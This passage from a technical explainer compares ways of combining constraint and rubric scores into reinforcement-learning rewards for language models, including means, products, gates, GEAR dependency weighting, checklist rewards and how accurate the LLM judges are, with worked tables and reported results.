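| Weighted mean | $\sum_i w_i p_i \,/\, \sum_i w_i$ | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Product | $\prod_i p_i$ | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Gate | $g \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0 |

Each note wins under at least one rule. The mean lets a gain on one constraint offset an equal loss on another, so note C wins on its tone even though it probably leaves out the father. A weighted mean also allows offsetting, but in different proportions. Here a loss of 0.1 on the father lowers the score as much as a loss of 0.3 on warmth. Fan and colleagues list several sources for such weights, including the people who design the rubric, preference data and adjustment during training. Even equal weights give constraints unequal influence if their reward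 gains differ. Whatever the weights, a policy can make up the reward it lost on a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out.

When one score falls, the product stays the same only if another rises in proportion. If one score halves, another has to double, which is impossible if that second score is already above 0.5. If any score is zero, the product is zero whatever the others are. For increases of the same size, raising the lowest score adds the most to the product. Raising note A's formality by 0.05 adds 0.045 to its product, while raising its warmth by 0.05 adds only 0.019.

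Taking the minimum prevents a high score from compensating for a low one. It also ignores every score except the lowest, so notes A and C tie, and making note A warmer would not raise its score. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) takes the minimum within each criterion instead of across criteria. Its judge scores whether a response satisfies the criterion, contains the required content and is supported by evidence. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score, and a weighted sum combines the criteria. Removing both the evidence checks and a cap on the reward for the whole response lowered results by 1.22 points on one medical benchmark and 2.59 on another. Each configuration had only one training run.

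With a gate, high scores on other constraints can't make up for failing an essential one, but the non-essential constraints can still compensate for each other. The drawback is that the combined score jumps at the gate's threshold, so a note that scores 0.49 for mentioning the father gets zero, while one that scores 0.51 gets the full mean of its scores.

Developers can also combine multiplication and averaging. VerIF, for example, multiplies the scores within each kind of constraint and then averages the two results.

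Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that a sum gives the same reward to different patterns of verdicts. They treat the pattern as evidence about one underlying quality, much as a statistical model of an exam estimates a student's ability from which questions they got right. A criterion counts for more if its verdict separates the current responses well. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, their method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO. The method assumes that every criterion indicates the same quality, which seems plausible for the steps of a diagnosis but less so for a word limit and a warm tone.

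### The chance of meeting every constraint

A developer might want the reward to equal the probability that a response satisfies every constraint. Suppose a response must meet five constraints and has a calibrated score of 0.9 on each. The mean, 0.9, is the expected share of constraints met. The product, $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, is the probability of meeting all five only if the five events are independent.

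Without that assumption, the individual probabilities give only a range. A response that meets all the constraints meets each one, so the probability of meeting all of them can't exceed the smallest $p_i$. For the lower limit, note that strict success fails if at least one constraint fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Therefore

$$\max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)\Big) \;\le\; P(\text{all met}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i$$

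For the five constraints, the probability of meeting all of them has a lower limit of $1 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ and an upper limit of 0.9. Both are possible. If 10 out of 100 responses fail each constraint and no response fails more than one, 50 responses meet all five. If the same 10 responses fail every constraint, 90 meet all five. The mean score is 0.9 in both cases. With ten constraints at 0.9, the range widens to 0 to 0.9, and the product of the scores is 0.35.

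Dependence can also change which response is best:

| Note | Lowest possible chance | Product | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Note B has the highest product, but if its possible failures never coincide, it has the lowest chance of the three notes of meeting every constraint. A note's minimum score is always the upper limit on that chance, so ranking notes by their minimum ranks them by their best case.

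Constraints on a single text are rarely independent. One phrase can affect several of them. For example, "Hi Tom" makes a note warmer and less formal. Some constraints compete for space, as when a short note has to mention the father, recall a shared memory and offer help. Others overlap in meaning, so a note that names the father also mentions him. An answer that breaks off halfway may fail nearly all of its constraints. When the scores represent shares of readers, differences in leniency also link them. If 70% of readers call a note warm and 70% call it formal, anywhere from 40% to 70% may call it both, and lenient readers, who tend to say yes to both, move that share toward 70%.

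Hard constraints don't add to this uncertainty once a correct program has checked the response, because the result is known. A pass leaves the product unchanged and a failure makes it 0. The independence assumption therefore matters only for the soft constraints. To estimate how they depend on one another, a developer needs labels for all of them on the same responses.

### Pass-or-fail checks next to graded scores

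Ren and colleagues use the plain mean of the scores as their reward, which gives program checks and classifier probabilities the same weight. But a program check scores either 0 or 1, while a classifier probability can fall anywhere in between. For example, a note with one word limit and one constraint on tone gets a reward of 0.775 if it passes the length check and scores 0.55 for tone, but only 0.475 if it fails the length check and scores 0.95 for tone. With only these two constraints, a note over the word limit can't get a higher reward than one within it, whatever their tone scores.

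Soft constraints can outweigh a failed hard check only if there are enough of them and their scores vary enough. With $k$ constraints in total, failing one more hard check lowers the reward by $1/k$. If $m$ of the constraints are soft and their scores all lie in a band of width $b$, they can make up at most $mb/k$, so the hard check decides the ranking whenever $mb$ is below 1. For scores between 0.55 and 0.95, two soft constraints can't outweigh one failed check. Three can, but only if the response that fails the check scores near the top of the band on all three and the other response scores near the bottom.

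The longest prompts in Ren and colleagues' data average about 3.1 soft constraints and 1.9 hard ones, so most of the constraints are soft. But a classifier trained on pseudo-labels may compress its scores, as in the earlier 90% and 40% example, where a success scores only 0.55 more than a failure.

Tone scores can fall in a narrow band and still be calibrated. If they are, the note with a mean score of 0.775 meets an expected 1.55 of its two constraints and the other meets 0.95, so the mean ranks them correctly by expected number met. The ranking becomes misleading when the band is narrow only because the classifier is underconfident.

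A model trained with the mean of its constraint scores can still miss at least one constraint in many of its responses. After Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, it met 82.5% of the constraints on CFBench, up from 80.0%, but it met every constraint in a prompt only 52% of the time, up from 47%.

Scoring hard and soft constraints on the same scale didn't help in the ablations, whether the classifier scored both or pass-or-fail verdicts replaced its probabilities. Neither change isolates the effect of mixing scales, because the first also gives up exact checks and the second also discards the classifier's uncertainty.

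#### Normalizing each score separately

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the combined reward, so the scores that vary most within a group have the most influence. If half the notes in a group pass the length check and the tone scores spread evenly from 0.55 to 0.95, the length check accounts for about 95% of the reward variance if length and tone are unrelated. Otherwise, the total variance also depends on how the two scores vary together, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) explains. Once every note passes the length check, the length score has zero variance and the update depends only on tone.

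*MO-GRPO* (2025) and *GDPO* (2026) therefore normalize each kind of reward within the group before adding the rewards. The next table shows this normalization for four new notes.

| Note | Length check | Tone | Mean reward | Ordinary advantage | Normalized separately, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0.55 | 0.775 | +0.73 | −0.41 |
| E | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | +1.21 | +1.00 |
| F | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | −1.21 | −1.00 |
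| G | 0 | 0.95 | 0.475 | −0.73 | +0.41 |

Notes D and G switch places. The length check and the tone now have the same total influence. *MO-GRPO* proves that with $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage is exactly $1/\sqrt{K}$. *GDPO* adds a second normalization over the whole batch, which keeps the size of the advantages stable as the number of rewards grows.

Separate normalization has a serious drawback for soft constraints. If the tone scores were 0.93, 0.94, 0.94 and 0.95, the last column would be the same, so a 0.02 difference in tone would rank an overlong note above one within its limit. Equalizing reward gains had a similar problem.

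### One rating or many verdicts

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) compares combining scores with a fixed formula to letting a judge combine them. A language model writes a rubric for each medical or scientific question, with 7.5 criteria on average, and labels each criterion by importance. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks every criterion yes or no, and the score is a weighted mean of these verdicts. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes the response earns credit for avoiding. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole labeled rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10.

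Under the explicit weights, an important criterion and an optional one add up to 1.0, the same as an essential one, so meeting both can make up for missing an essential one. Under implicit aggregation, the judge can treat a missing essential fact as disqualifying, but nobody knows how it weighs the criteria against each other or whether it will weigh them the same way for the next response.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO under both methods. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Compared with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Most of that gain can't come from how the scores were combined, because the baseline had no rubric.

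The two methods also differ in more than aggregation, because the explicit judge returned only verdicts while the implicit judge could choose among ten grades. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on separate verdicts from QwQ produced a better policy than training on a single verdict, so a judge that combines the constraints itself may do well only when it can give a graded answer.

An ablation on 1,000 HealthBench prompts tests the parts of the rubric:

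| Rubric | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria, no importance labels | 38.8% |
| No pitfall criteria | 37.2% |
| All criteria with labels | 37.2% |

Keeping only the essential criteria gave the lowest score, so the less important ones are useful. The score was 1.6 points higher without the importance labels, but Gunjal and colleagues consider such differences minimal. The 1.6-point gap could well be chance, since a seemingly similar set-up elsewhere in their experiments scored 35.9% instead of 37.2%. The ablation gives no reason to spend much effort on tuning weights.

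### A gate for essential criteria

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a gate to stop additional criteria from making up for failures on essential ones. They train a model that answers questions about images. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the response and a program compares it with the target. Otherwise, a judge scores the criterion 0, 0.5 or 1.

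Before combining the scores, the method spreads out scores that are close together. Texts with one and ten transcription errors may both have a similarity above 0.9, which gives GRPO little basis for distinguishing them. Within each group of responses, the method rescales a criterion's scores to a new range. The range starts at 0 if the lowest score is below a threshold and at 0.5 otherwise. It ends at 1 if the highest score is above the threshold and at 0.5 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so no response gets full credit when every response in the group fails.

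The reward is then

$$R = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k \tilde{s}_k$$

where $\tilde{s}_k$ is the stretched score. The content gate $m_{\text{content}}$ is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate $m_{\text{format}}$ is 0 for violations such as repetition loops or mixed languages.

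Stretching the scores makes this gate stricter than it looks. Suppose a response scores 0.95 on two essential criteria and the best response in its group scores 0.96 on both. After stretching, the first response is below 1 on both, so its reward is 0. If every response had scored 0.95 on both, all of them would have kept their full reward. This problem could arise with tone scores from a classifier, but not with exact verdicts of 0 or 1.

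Yu and colleagues compared their full system with training that checks only the final answer. The table gives the average over 15 benchmarks for three sets of training data. The untrained model scored 73.5.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubrics with gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but small, and Yu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method by its average on these same benchmarks. Besides the gate, the system differs from the baseline in its rubrics, stretched scores and specially trained judge. No ablation removes the gate alone, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

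A gate also depends on reliable scores. The trained judge was right on 95% of the criteria in a test set, about 61% of which programs could check. Suppose a response satisfies three essential criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, independently. The gate then removes the whole reward about 14% of the time. With an error rate of 20%, which is more plausible for tone, that rises to about 49%.

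### Constraints that depend on one another

Some constraints make sense only if another one holds. A judge might give a note 0.9 for "praises his character" because it praises somebody, even though the note never makes clear that this person is the father. A mean still counts the 0.9 in full. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEAR, a method that reduces the credit for a constraint when its precondition probably fails.

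A language model first reads the prompt and the rubric and links criteria that depend on one another. It does this once per prompt, without seeing any responses. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of the dependent criterion's score that remains if the precondition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation link, where the criterion applies only under a certain condition.

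GEAR treats each criterion as an event that either happens or doesn't, and the judge's score $p_i$ as the probability of that event. A criterion without preconditions keeps its score. For the others, GEAR starts with the preconditions and works through the links:

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\big)$$

The product runs over all the preconditions $j$ of criterion $i$. Each factor is the average share retained: all of it if the precondition holds, which has probability $q_j$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ if it doesn't. If the note scores 0.2 for mentioning the father, its 0.9 for praise becomes:

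| Link | $\lambda$ | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 |
| Weak prerequisite | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.68 = 0.61 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.32 |
| Activation | 0 | 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 |

The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores divided by the sum of the positive weights. A retention factor of 1 gives the ordinary weighted mean, and a factor of 0 multiplies the two scores, so GEAR ranges between the mean and the product. GEAR also applies to penalties, which have negative weights. For the instruction "if you mention the funeral, give the date", a note that never mentions the funeral should lose no points for omitting the date.

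#### Results and ablations

Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO, changing only how the scores were aggregated. "Flat" means the ordinary weighted mean. "Hard gating" uses the same links but counts a dependent criterion either fully or not at all. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Policy and aggregation | HealthBench | WritingBench | PLawBench (legal cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
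| Qwen2.5-7B, flat | 56.7 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hard gating | 54.6 | 72.5 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GEAR | 62.9 | 79.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, flat | 54.1 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hard gating | 53.0 | 72.7 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GEAR | 62.5 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 73.9 |

GEAR's lead is many times larger than the standard deviation between runs, which was at most 0.9. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred the GEAR policy's response in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. In the training method of Gunjal and colleagues, replacing their explicit weighted mean with GEAR raised the Qwen average from 59.6 to 65.1. The results don't include scores for the policies before training, so they don't show how much training with the flat reward helped.

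The ablations on Qwen show which parts matter:

| Aggregation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Flat | 66.4 |
| Same number of links, placed at random | 65.6 |
| Correct links, one retention factor for all | 70.0 |
| Flat, with the conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 |
| GEAR | 72.6 |

Random links don't help, so the gain isn't explained by lowering some scores alone. The most practical result is in the fourth row, where rewriting "praises his character" as "mentions the father and praises his character" gives more than half of GEAR's gain without a new formula.

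Lv and colleagues also tested stricter links by raising every retention factor to the fourth power, so that a weak prerequisite retained only 13% and a strong one almost nothing. The average fell to 68.0, still 4 points above hard gating. At that strength, the main remaining difference is that GEAR uses the precondition's probability, while hard gating reduces it to a yes or no. Hard gating's lower score therefore seems to come more from this cut-off than from its severity, because the cut-off turns a small error about the precondition into the loss of the whole dependent score.

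Lv and colleagues also measured how much credit a response still gets for a criterion when its precondition fails. By the judge's scores, GEAR reduced this unearned credit by 96.5%, from 0.0922 to 0.0032. When the precondition and the dependent criterion both scored at least 0.5, GEAR kept only 27% of the dependent score, compared with 19% for hard gating. The 27% is strangely low, because the formula keeps at least half when a criterion has a single precondition with no preconditions of its own, and 70% of dependent criteria have only one. On 300 cases that people labeled, GEAR reduced the unearned credit from 0.082 to 0.010 and kept 65% of the legitimate credit, which is easier to reconcile with the formula.

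People who checked 180 of the links judged 91.7% valid, though nobody measured how many links the model had missed. GEAR can represent only relations in which a failed precondition lowers another score. It cannot represent alternatives, where satisfying one constraint should fully make up for missing the other. For example, a note might need either to recall a memory of the father or to offer practical help.

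## When partial credit gives a better training signal

A developer who averages the verdicts on single constraints gives partial credit. A condolence note that meets four of its five constraints gets 0.8, even if the user has no use for a note that breaks one. The alternative is to ask the judge one question, whether the response does everything the instruction requires, and to reward only a yes. Dash and colleagues analyze when the average is the better reward. They call training on it Soft-RLVR when a separate model does the judging. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, usually means training on program checks.)

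Let $Y_k$ be 1 if a response truly meets constraint $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. For $K$ constraints, strict success $S$ is the product of these values, and the partial-credit target $M$ is their mean. The gap $\Delta = M - S$ is 0 for a response that meets every constraint or none, and largest for one that misses exactly one. The note that meets four of five has $M = 0.8$ and $S = 0$, so $\Delta = 0.8$. Dash and colleagues treat strict success as the correct target, but a user who would happily send an 83-word note might disagree, and for that user the gap is not an error.

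### Less noise, more bias

Let $p$ be the share of successful responses that a whole-response judge accepts, and $q$ the share of failing responses that it rejects. Let $p'$ and $q'$ be the same rates for verdicts on single constraints.

If a verdict is 1 with probability $\mu$, its variance is $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is never more than 1/4. When the $K$ verdicts on a response are independent, the variance of their average is

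$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k(1-\mu_k) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K^2}\cdot\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4K}$$

For five constraints this is at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict, because errors on different constraints partly cancel. The expected value of the average, however, doesn't depend on how many verdicts go into it:

$$(1-q') + \alpha' M, \qquad \alpha' = p' + q' - 1$$

Even a perfect judge scores the near miss 0.8 when the strict target is 0. This difference is a bias that a longer checklist does not remove.

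In this kind of training, the update from one response is its reward minus a baseline, multiplied by a direction that makes the response more likely. The direction is the same for both rewards, so Dash and colleagues compare the squared errors of the rewards, which equal squared bias plus variance. A whole-response verdict on a failing response has a squared error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, or $1 - q$ on average. Their theorem states that, with independent verdicts, the checklist's error is no larger than the single judgment's in two cases:

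- the response is a strict success, and $p' \ge p$
- the response fails, and $(1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$

Suppose the condolence note has five constraints and the judge is right 90% of the time on each, whether the note meets it or not. Suppose also that, when asked about the whole note, the judge accepts 70% of successful notes and rejects 70% of failed ones. The table uses the actual variance, 0.09/5 = 0.018, instead of the upper bound.

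| Constraints met | Expected checklist reward | Checklist: squared error | Single judgment: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

For the note that meets one constraint, the bias is 0.26 and the error is $0.26^2 + 0.018 \approx 0.09$. For the note that meets four, the bias is 0.74 and the error is $0.74^2 + 0.018 \approx 0.57$. By this measure, the checklist helps on poor responses and full successes but hurts on near misses. With these accuracies, it does worse on any failing response that meets more than about 56% of its constraints, even if the checklist has a hundred items.

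### Comparisons within a group

Squared error is an imperfect guide to training, though. A judge that rejects everything has no error on failing responses, but a policy can't learn from it. The analysis also subtracts the same baseline from every reward, whereas GRPO calculates a baseline from each group's rewards. If all eight notes in a group meet four constraints, the checklist gives each a reward of about 0.74, and subtracting the group mean removes all of the bias.

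GRPO depends more on how often the reward ranks a better response above a worse one. The next table compares a full success with a near miss, using the same accuracies and independent errors. The last row uses the five separate verdicts but rewards only a response that passes all of them.

| Reward | Success scores higher | Tie | Near miss scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgment | 49% | 42% | 9% |
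| Average of five verdicts | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 1 if all five verdicts are yes, otherwise 0 | 55% | 42% | 3% |

The average separates the success from the near miss more often than the single judgment does, even though its squared error on the near miss is nearly twice as large. Requiring five yeses, an option the theorem doesn't cover, produces more ties but fewer wrong orderings.

Partial credit also provides a signal when full successes are rare. If a policy meets each of five constraints half the time, independently, one response in 32 meets them all, and 78% of groups of eight responses contain no full success. In those groups, a strict reward would be 0 for every response even if scored without error, while the average score across constraints would still favor responses that met more of them.

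The average can also tie, when every response meets the same number of instructions. *MDP-GRPO* (Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a term that compares each reward with a fixed reference of 0.5. The full method, which also changes several other parts of GRPO, improved strict success by up to 5% on a small Llama model. But when all the responses in a group narrowly fail with the same score, the added term reinforces them, which brings back the bias that GRPO had cancelled.

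### Linked errors

The $1/(4K)$ bound assumes independent errors. Dash and colleagues remove one source of dependence by asking the judge about each constraint in a separate call. When a single call covers several criteria, the verdict on one may change with the others on the list, a problem that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies. Errors in separate calls can still be correlated because the same judge reads the same text each time. For example, a judge that misreads "Hi Tom" as a quotation could get both warmth and formality wrong.

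If the errors have an average correlation of $\varphi$, the variance of the average is about $1 + (K-1)\varphi$ times as large, and $K$ verdicts are worth only

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured this for Claude Haiku 4.5 on 180 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist. The correlation was 0.063, so the ten verdicts were worth about 6.4. The number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 for independent errors. About half of the excess arose because some checklist items were harder to judge than others.

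A judge's errors may be more correlated across soft qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that a judge's ratings of different traits of an essay stay correlated after statistical adjustment, with median correlations of 0.19 and 0.37 on two sets of essays. Human raters' correlations were mostly higher. These are correlations between ratings, not errors, but if errors on five soft constraints had a correlation of 0.37, the five verdicts would give about as much information as two independent ones.

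Adding judges helps less than their number suggests, because they often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth 2.2 independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the most confident errors of Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for rubric criteria. Language model judges repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if errors were independent.

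Errors can also be correlated across responses to the same prompt. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) estimates a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight responses when programs check mathematical answers, though differences in difficulty between prompts may cause part of it. An error that affects all eight rewards equally does little harm in GRPO.

In the five-constraint example, linked errors don't change which reward has the lower squared error. Even if the judge's five errors always occurred together, the variance would rise only from 0.018 to 0.09, and the squared error for the note that meets one constraint would be 0.16, still well below 0.30. Linked errors would do more harm when comparing a success with a near miss, because the expected rewards differ by only 0.16 and the checklist relies on low noise to tell them apart.

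### Training with a separate judge

Dash and colleagues tested Soft-RLVR on Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, with 56,339 prompts whose constraints belong to the 25 types in IFEval. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist of usually five to eight yes-or-no questions for each prompt beforehand. GPT-OSS-20B or the larger GPT-OSS-120B then judged each response, without access to the stored list of constraints.

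"Soft" in the name refers only to the average across constraints. When the method samples several answers to one checklist question, it uses a cut-off to turn the share of yes answers into 0 or 1 before averaging. In the runs with a separate judge, it samples only one answer per question. The experiments therefore test partial credit, not probabilities for single constraints.

The table shows the results after 500 training steps.

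| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Single judgment, 20B judge | 80.8 | – | – |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Single judgment, 120B judge | 85.6 | 88.0 | 39.2 |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.0 | 90.2 | 40.0 |
| Program checks | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |

With the checklist, the smaller judge produced 69% of the gain that program checks did, and the larger judge produced 74%. Fine-tuning the policy on responses written by GPT-OSS-120B was less effective. It brought the IFEval score to 81.9% and lowered the MATH500 score by 4 points.

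The checklist's advantage over a single judgment depends on the judge. With the smaller judge, the checklist leads by 3.4 points on IFEval, or about 18 of the 541 prompts. With the larger judge, the single judgment leads by 0.6 points, or about three prompts. Dash and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a stronger judge's scores contain less noise for averaging to remove.

#### Measured accuracy

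To connect the results to the theorem, they had both judges grade responses from the untrained policy and used the program checks as ground truth. For single constraints, they gave the judges the true constraints instead of DeepSeek-R1's questions.

| Judge | Accepts successful responses | Rejects failing responses | Accepts met constraints | Rejects broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.7% | 66.2% | 87.3% | 71.7% |
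| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 70.9% | 86.0% | 71.2% |

The smaller judge accepted 48% of the successful responses and 34% of the failing ones, yet training on its single judgments added 6.9 points. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows why such a weak signal can work. Under GRPO with 0-or-1 rewards, the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by $(p + q - 1)/\sigma$, where $p + q - 1$ is the gap between the judge's two acceptance rates, here 0.139, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Because the gap is positive, the updates favor good responses on average.

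These figures may also understate the judge's accuracy. Dash and colleagues describe a prompt that asks for two science fiction books and a set closing phrase. A response with *1984* and *Brave New World* passes the program checks, but a judge might reject it because it classes the books as political fiction. The comparison counts that as a mistake by the judge, even though the program checks can't assess genre.

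They also report that partial-credit bias was small enough to satisfy their sufficient condition for 81.5% of the responses, but this figure mostly reflects how few responses were partly correct. For a failing response, the condition on bias alone is $\alpha'\Delta \le q' - q$. With the measured accuracies, this requires the gap $\Delta$ to be at most 0.093 for the smaller judge and about 0.005 for the larger one. A response that meets just one of ten constraints has a gap of 0.1. The condition therefore holds for responses that meet all or none of the constraints, and for practically none in between, which would explain why both judges have exactly the same percentage. Checklist training worked anyway, which suggests that squared error exaggerates the harm of partial credit under GRPO.

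#### Judge and checklist quality

In shorter runs of 200 steps, Dash and colleagues varied the checklist source and the judge. The table shows the trained policy's IFEval score.

| Checklist | Untrained policy as judge | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the untrained policy | – | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| True constraints | – | 85.9 | 86.6 |

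Training with program checks reached 87.2% after the same number of steps. Training with the larger judge, using the true constraints as the checklist, came within 0.6 points of that, even though this judge accepts nearly 29% of broken constraints. Replacing the true constraints with DeepSeek-R1's questions lowered the score by another 2.6 points with the larger judge, and by 3.5 points with the smaller one. So unsystematic errors in the verdicts seem to do less damage than using the wrong questions.

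A checklist can go wrong by adding a requirement nobody stated, such as "Is the response engaging?", or by combining two constraints in one question. A missing constraint is probably worse, because no judge can penalize a violation the checklist doesn't mention. A weak judge can also make a good checklist useless, as the untrained policy did when it judged responses using DeepSeek-R1's questions.

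### Learning only the easier constraint

Partial credit can also trap a policy on near misses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy in which every possible response has its own logit. During training, that logit changes at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward).

Suppose a policy produces one particular near miss 30% of the time, a full success 1% of the time, and many different failures the other 69%. If the rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0, the average is 0.16. The near miss's logit grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the success's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008. The near miss gains so much faster that the success becomes less likely, although its reward is twice as high. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning the success for arbitrarily long if the success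 is rare enough at the start. If the near miss earned 0, the policy would move directly toward the success.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints from Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench benchmark. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the strict reward gave 1 only when both were met. When the policy initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the strict reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some unequal cases, however, the policy learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and the strict reward failed, so the starting rates alone don't determine which reward works better.

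*AdvancedIF* (2025) found a clearer advantage for strict rewards. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick on prompts written by people, using one fine-tuned model to write the checklists and another to judge the responses. On their benchmark, the share of responses that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1% when the reward required every verdict to be yes, but only to 53.6% when the reward was the average verdict. The average reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier turns of a conversation (64.4% against 56.4%), but it left the policy below its starting point on complex single-turn requests. The strict reward may have done better overall because the policy already succeeded about half the time, and such a policy seldom needs partial credit to get a training signal.

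Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing between partial credit and pass-or-fail scoring by changing the instruction. When a response fails, their method can remove the constraints it broke from the prompt and train on the response as a full success for the shorter prompt. For example, a note that is warm and formal but too long becomes a correct answer once the word limit is removed. The policy learns from the failed attempt without being rewarded for the long note as an answer to the original request.

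### Untested on tone

Dash and colleagues could measure the judges' errors only because programs can check IFEval's constraints, so their IFEval scores cover only hard constraints. A checklist question about content may have influenced training, but the benchmark does not score whether responses satisfy it. They acknowledge that subjective tasks may not divide into separate pass-or-fail items, and they trained only one size of policy.

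The analysis would need a different target for tone, because readers disagree about whether $Y_k$ is 0 or 1. One reader may consider a response a near miss while another considers it a full success, so giving it no reward would also be an error.

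## How often judges misjudge soft constraints

People have to decide whether a response meets a constraint such as "warm but formal", because no program can supply the right answer. Researchers collect responses from several models, ask annotators to mark each constraint as met or broken, and compare a judge's verdicts with those labels. The judge can mistakenly mark a met constraint as broken or a broken one as met. Overall accuracy combines these two errors and mostly reflects how well the judge does on the more common label.

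Suppose annotators find that 75 of 100 constraints are met and 25 are broken. The table compares three hypothetical judges.

| Judge | Met constraints accepted | Broken constraints rejected | Accuracy | F1, met | F1, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75% | 0.86 | 0 |
| Lenient | 72 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 82% | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Even-handed | 60 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 80% | 0.86 | 0.67 |

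The lenient judge has the highest accuracy but accepts 15 of the 25 broken constraints. The even-handed judge would be more useful for training, because with pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's learning signal depends on the gap between the share of met constraints a judge accepts and the share of broken ones it accepts. That gap is 60 points for the even-handed judge (80% against 20%) and 36 points for the lenient judge (96% against 60%).

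The F1 score for broken constraints combines the share of "no" verdicts that are right with the share of broken constraints that the judge catches. It depends on how common broken constraints are. The even-handed judge is right 80% of the time on both satisfied and broken constraints, but its F1 is lower for broken constraints because they are rarer. If half the constraints were broken, both F1 scores would be 0.80.

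### Missed violations in ordinary responses

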